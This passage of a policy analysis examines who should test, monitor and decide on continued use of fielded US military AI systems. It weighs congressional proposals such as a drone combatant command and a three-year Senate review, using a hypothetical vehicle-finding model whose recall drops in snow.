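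Section 218 adds to the director's work by requiring evaluation of data throughout the life of software programs on the oversight list. The fiscal 2026 act also orders the director to assess three named efforts in the annual report, including the command and data system for homeland missile defense and the Joint Fires Network, which connects sensors with weapons. If either is on the software pathway, the director must use section 218's approach. Congress has therefore asked the office to do more continuous evaluation with about half its former civilian positions.

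Automation could make up for some of the loss. Henninger told the Senate Armed Services Committee that digital tools would take over routine tasks and free her staff for harder analysis. Software can rerun a model on a withheld dataset every night, but it helps less when a program office argues that a 12-point fall in recall doesn't matter. A tester's seniority and knowledge of the mission count most in those disputes.

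### The reports disappear from the public website

On 30 July 2026 the director's office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. According to POGO, the publications page then offered only the current oversight list, and readers needed a Common Access Card to open it. The Department issues these cards to military personnel, government staff and certain contractors. Henninger ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. As a nominee, she had listed transparency with Congress and others among her priorities.

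A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News. The worry is reasonable in principle. Each report contains only unclassified facts, but software can now combine thousands of them with little effort, and the result may reveal more than any single page.

Security is a weaker reason to hide reports that had been public for years than to withhold future ones, because any serious adversary could already have copies of the old reports. POGO found on 17 August that the removed files were still on the same website for anyone who knew their addresses, and it has published its own archive.

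The removal also appears to conflict with the law. Section 139 requires the open version of the annual report to go to Congress, and a separate statute requires the Department to post such reports on a public website. POGO sees no exception for a general wish to improve security. An older law listed the annual report among those due to end in 2021, but Congress has since removed the expiry date from section 139 and required new material in the report. Congress evidently expects the reports to continue.

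Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth on 12 August, urging him to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They asked 26 questions, including whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to remove from the oversight list, and requested answers by 26 August. Five days after that deadline, Defense News reported that readers still needed a card to see the collection and mentioned no reply from the Department.

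Congress should still receive its own copies, so the loss mainly affects people outside government. The annual report was one of the few ways they could find out whether the director had evaluated a particular AI system. The next report is due by 31 January 2027.

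## Should one body hold the authority?

Several proposals would put some of the four powers over a fielded AI system in one office, or write into law who holds them. None would give all four to the same body.

The hypothetical vehicle finder is useful for comparing the proposals. Suppose the Army bought it through the middle tier, and the test director has not put it on the oversight list. A brigade in Europe is using it to help choose artillery targets when heavy snow arrives. Recall falls from 81 to 54 percent in a day, but nine in ten of the boxes it draws still contain a vehicle, so the analysts do not notice the drop.

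A good arrangement would detect the fall, warn the brigade and get it a better model. Switching the model off would make matters worse, because without it the brigade's few analysts would find only 27 percent of the vehicles.

### A champion inside one service

The National Academies committee recommended in 2023 that the Air Force's leaders formally name a general or senior civilian as champion for AI testing. It wanted the champion to have enough authority and money to change how the service tests AI.

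The proposal would mainly strengthen the power to demand evidence. A champion could make every program office save the data that testers need and pay for monitoring after fielding. The Air Force's test agency could still judge the results, and commanders would still decide whether to use the system. The Secretary of the Air Force would have to settle whether the champion could overrule a program manager who refused.

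The Air Force does not appear to have announced a champion with such powers. In 2023 it already had a chief of AI test and operations, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who also commanded a test group at Eglin. But a colonel ranks below the kind of official the committee had in mind. The Department's AI manual of December 2024 requires monitoring after fielding but divides the work between program managers and test agencies.

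### A permanent successor to the assessment team

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act created a team to write the Department's framework for assessing AI models. The section also provides for a permanent successor to the team, which the Secretary is due to name by June 2030, four and a half years after the act became law.

The successor could have the power to demand and judge evidence about major AI systems. It might also inherit the process for approving particular uses, which would give it some say over continued use. It is unclear whether the successor could withdraw an approval after a model got worse.

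The choice of successor matters more than the duties it is given. The Chief Digital and AI Officer leads the team and is the obvious candidate, but also supplies the Department's main chatbots. The test director would be more independent of the suppliers, but the director's legal duties center on combat equipment, so Congress might have to widen them first.

### A wider remit for the test director

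GAO has asked whether the law should explicitly give the director oversight of middle-tier programs. The director can already designate such a program for oversight, but the services can argue that Congress meant to exempt it from the usual tests. An explicit rule would weaken that argument. Making oversight mandatory would also stop a director from quietly leaving these programs off the oversight list.

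This would strengthen the director's power to approve test plans and judge the results, but it would not by itself let the director order a retest or stop a unit from using a system. A program on the software pathway could also remain under section 218, which forbids the director from requiring a specific test plan.

The office would need more people. Its four warfare areas have 28 civilian positions. Adding the roughly 95 middle-tier efforts that were off the oversight list in February 2026 to the 2025 list would bring the total to about 270 programs, or nearly 10 for each position.

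### A command that uses and judges drones

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a much larger shift, to a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Section 917 of the committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) leaves the choice to the President, who "may" establish the command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* instead describes the committee as wanting to mandate it.

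If the President created the command, its commander would be "the principal operational test and evaluation functional authority" for all programs involving these systems. The commander would determine whether the systems are effective and suitable, and could write test plans, set up test ranges and issue "independent reports". The command would cover drones in the air, on land and at sea, along with the AI that makes them autonomous. The vehicle finder would probably be covered, although a model that only draws boxes is a borderline case of autonomy. A chatbot or a platform such as Maven probably would not be.

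Senate staff described centralization as a temporary remedy for slow fielding. According to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, one staffer described a long Pentagon debate over whether to centralize the work early and return it to the services later. Another complained that an earlier drone program, Replicator, had bought equipment without a coherent way to deliver trained units to commanders. The bill sets no date for returning test authority to the services.

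#### When the user is the evaluator

The same commander would train drone forces, develop their doctrine and help other commands use them. A subordinate command would write the requirements for new systems and also exercise the special test authorities. The Secretary could let the commander buy small quantities for experiments and early fielding, in contracts of up to $20 million. The commander could also buy, without that limit, from catalogs the services had already priced.

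Suppose the command requires a drone's model to find 80 percent of vehicles, and the model finds 76 percent in the test. The commander could lower the requirement to 75 percent and declare the drone effective. That might be sensible if crews had done well with the drone in exercises. But an outsider could not easily tell whether the commander had learned something from the crews or just needed drones by spring. Under the usual arrangement, the Army's test agency reports that the model scored 76 percent against a requirement of 80, and somebody else has to defend fielding the drone anyway.

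Air Combat Command also tests equipment that its own squadrons use, but the Air Force's independent test agency normally tests major programs first. The new command could make both the first judgment and the later ones.

Combining the roles has advantages. The testers would know how crews use the drones, and could change a test as soon as the enemy changed tactics. They could also report faults directly to the people writing the next requirement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported that the committee expected the command to provide guardrails as well as new authorities.

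A critical article in Common Dreams points out that the Pentagon is considering cutting combatant commands to reduce bureaucracy, and describes such commands as expensive and likely to seek more responsibilities. That tendency matters for testing because a commander whose budget grows with the number of drones has a reason to find them effective.

#### Who would check the commander?

The Senate Armed Services Committee preserved the test director's "oversight responsibilities" for programs on the oversight list. The clause is headed "exclusion", but its text does not remove those programs from the commander's authority. The commander and the director could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same drone, and the bill does not settle whose would count. It also leaves unclear what the services' test agencies would still do.

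Cheap drones are the least likely to be on the list, so the check would be weakest for much of what the command handled. The Secretary would have to report to Congress each year on how well the command did its testing, but would also be the commander's superior.

The commander would gain the power to judge evidence and much of the power to demand it, but the power over continued use would mostly stay with those who hold it now. Under section 917, the commander could not control forces in another command's area unless that area's commander handed over control or the Secretary ordered it.

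### The Senate's three-year review

Section 1647 of the same bill would put many of the rules in Directive 3000.09 into law and add an expiry date. The Arms Control Association traces the text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Coons (2026) published a version with almost the same requirement for "routine testing" of deployed AI across its life cycle.

Section 1647 would have the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or someone else the Secretary chose, review each covered system before development and again before fielding, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the reviewer would have to verify that the owner had a way to monitor changes in the system's environment, data and use. The section would not require approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, who takes part in both decisions today. The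 proposal would concentrate judgment in an official who already oversees the AI office and the board that waives rules to speed up fielding.

Each verification would last three years. After that, the system would need another review "as if it had not been deployed". This is a little like a flight clearance, because somebody would have to renew the approval. But section 1647 does not require units to stop using a system whose verification has lapsed.

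The rule for variants could weaken the review further. A "substantially similar" version of a verified system would also count as verified, and the bill does not define the phrase. If the contractor retrained a weapon's model every month, 36 versions could rely on one review. Each might differ only slightly from the one before it, but the last could behave quite differently from the first.

#### New duties for the test director

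Section 1647 would also widen the test director's role more than an explicit rule on middle-tier programs would. The director would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, regardless of their acquisition pathway or whether they are on the oversight list. After the initial operational test, the service would collect data and test further changes "as directed by the Director".

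The director already has some of this power over autonomous weapons, but only under a policy that the Department can change. The bill would put that power into law and extend it to AI that supports lethal targeting. Section 1647 does not specify how the power would fit with the alternative test pathway in section 218, which another section of the bill would amend. It also does not give the director more staff.

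#### What the review would miss

The review would cover only lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, such as a model that helps confirm a target. It would not cover a logistics model, even if a bad forecast left a brigade without fuel.

The vehicle finder would seem to qualify once the brigade used its boxes to confirm targets, but the bill exempts unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. A lawyer could argue that only the drone is exempt, or that both the drone and the model are.

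Section 1647 also has a broad emergency clause, under which nothing in the section should be read as preventing rapid deployment of military capabilities in a crisis or war. The Department could cite this clause to keep using an unverified system during an operation, when a loss of accuracy does the most harm.

The Senate version would require the Secretary to keep a central record, modeled on aviation safety reporting, of failures, unexpected behavior and near misses. Operators could report concerns without fear of reprisal. Like the House's separate incident program, the record could reveal that units in different places had the same problem. But the Senate version would not require limits on use after a report.

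### The House's rewrite of the autonomy directive

Section 1513 of the House proposal would have the Department revise Directive 3000.09 to cover more AI and more of its working life. The wording quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine covers systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force, including those used to plan operations and develop targets. It covers earlier stages of an attack than the Senate's review does. The vehicle finder would be easier to include under this wording because its boxes help the brigade choose targets, even though its drone carries no weapon.

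The new policy's timetable for reviewing approved systems would strengthen the power to demand evidence, because approval would no longer be a one-time decision. Twice-yearly reports on which systems the Department had restricted or suspended would let Congress ask why one service had suspended a model that another still used.

But the Department would decide who holds the powers when it wrote the policy, which would include the procedure for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its model. The program manager would keep much the same discretion as now if the manager decided which changes were material, but would lose some if the test director decided.

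Periodic review and review after a change would catch different faults. In the snow example, the contractor has not changed the vehicle finder, so a rule about material changes to the model would not apply, and the next periodic review might be months away. The rapid fielding procedure could still help once the contractor had a version that worked in snow.

### Where the fiscal 2027 bills stand

None of these proposals from the House and Senate bills had become law by early December 2026, and no final text of the fiscal 2027 act had appeared. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate committee approved its bill 18 to 9 in June, but a motion to let the full Senate take it up failed on 14 July, with 50 votes for and 46 against, short of the 60 needed.

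In September, POGO (2026) expected the two chambers to begin negotiating a joint text soon, and thought the Senate might use its committee's bill. In that case, the drone command and the three-year review could enter the negotiations without debate by the full Senate. The negotiators would have to reconcile the Senate's review with the House's revised directive, which overlap but cover different systems.

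Such delays are common. Since fiscal 1977, defense authorization acts have become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began, which would have been mid-November this year. The fiscal 2026 act became law on 18 December.

### The snow case under each design

In every row of this table, the commander in Europe could still decide whether the brigade kept using the vehicle finder. The designs differ in who might discover the problem and who would judge it. The first row assumes that the Army had adopted the Air Force proposal.

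| Design | Who might detect the fall? | Who would judge it? | What could go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service champion | Program office, using data the champion made it save | Army test agency | The result arrives after the operation |
| Successor to the section 1533 team | Nobody, if the rule on major systems stays the same | Nobody | The model has only 60 users, too few to count as major |
| Test director with a wider remit | Director's staff, if the Army sends them data | Director and Army test agency | The director can only recommend a change |
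| Drone command | Its specialists in Europe | The command's own testers | The command defends a model it chose |
| Senate review | Army, through required monitoring | Test director | The exemption for unarmed platforms applies |
| House section 1513 | Whoever the new policy makes responsible | Whoever the new policy makes responsible | The next review is months away |

The drone command would probably act fastest, because it could have both users and testers in the theater. Its specialists could compare the boxes with sharper images, find the missed vehicles and ask for a new version within days. The test director would be more likely to publish an unwelcome finding, but would probably learn of the fall in performance later.

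All the designs depend on somebody keeping a record of the vehicles the model missed. If the drone saved only the marked images, a new office with broad powers would know no more than the brigade.

### The case for concentration

The simplest reason to put the powers in one place is that it would make responsibility clear. Today, if the vehicle finder misses half the enemy's vehicles, the program manager can say that the approved trigger did not require a retest, the test agency can say that nobody told it about the snow, and the commander can say that the Army supplied the model. All of these answers may be true. If one office had to check the model's performance, Congress would at least know whom to question.

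Testers who understand machine learning are scarce, which is another reason to centralize. A central office would be more likely to have enough of them to separate advisers from evaluators, and it could move them to the programs that needed them most.

A central office could also combine evidence from many units. Suppose a faulty update cuts recall from 81 to 71 percent everywhere, and five brigades each check 40 vehicles. The standard error of one brigade's result is:

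√(0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

A ten-point fall in one brigade could easily be chance. Across all 200 vehicles, the standard error is about 3 points, so a fall that large is hard to dismiss as chance.

### The case against it

Averaging across brigades can also hide a local failure. Suppose only one of the five brigades is in the snow, where recall is 54 percent, while the other four still find 81 percent. Across all 200 vehicles, recall falls by about 5 points, less than twice the standard error. In the snowy brigade it falls by 27 points, more than three times the standard error for its 40 vehicles. A central office that looked only at the average might miss a problem that the brigade could have found from its own results.

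Even with the right numbers, a distant office may choose the wrong response. It could see that 54 percent recall fails the Army's requirement and withdraw the model, without knowing that the brigade had too few analysts to replace it. Central approval can also create a queue, and a brigade waiting a month for permission to install a better model will keep missing vehicles.

A single office is also easier to weaken. When the Secretary cut the test director's staff in May 2025, the services still had their own test agencies. If Congress had already moved all operational testing into the director's office, the same cuts would have done much more damage.

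Supporters of a single office can answer that several small offices, each under pressure from its own service chief, may all lack the nerve or the staff to object. But several offices are more likely to produce at least one disagreement, which outsiders can learn from.

### Which powers belong together?

The case for a single office is strongest when the task is demanding and judging evidence. A central body could set minimum retest triggers, hold the independent test datasets and compare results across units. Its reports would be more credible if it neither bought nor supplied the models, which counts against giving the role to the AI office or the proposed drone command. The test director fits the role best but would need more staff and clearer authority over fielded software.

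The decision on continued use depends more on local facts, so it makes sense to leave it with the commander. For the vehicle finder, the central body would report that recall had fallen to 54 percent in snow. The commander could keep using the model but would have to record why, tell the brigade about the missed vehicles and set a date to review the decision.

The authority to withdraw a model is harder to assign. If a model might attack friendly troops, every unit should probably stop using it until somebody has checked it, even if one commander wants to continue. But a model that misses more trucks than before can stay in use where the alternative is worse. A central power to suspend models would therefore need a narrow trigger, based on the harm a fault could cause as well as the loss of accuracy. Neither the Senate's review nor its drone command includes such a trigger, and section 1513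 would leave the Department to write one.
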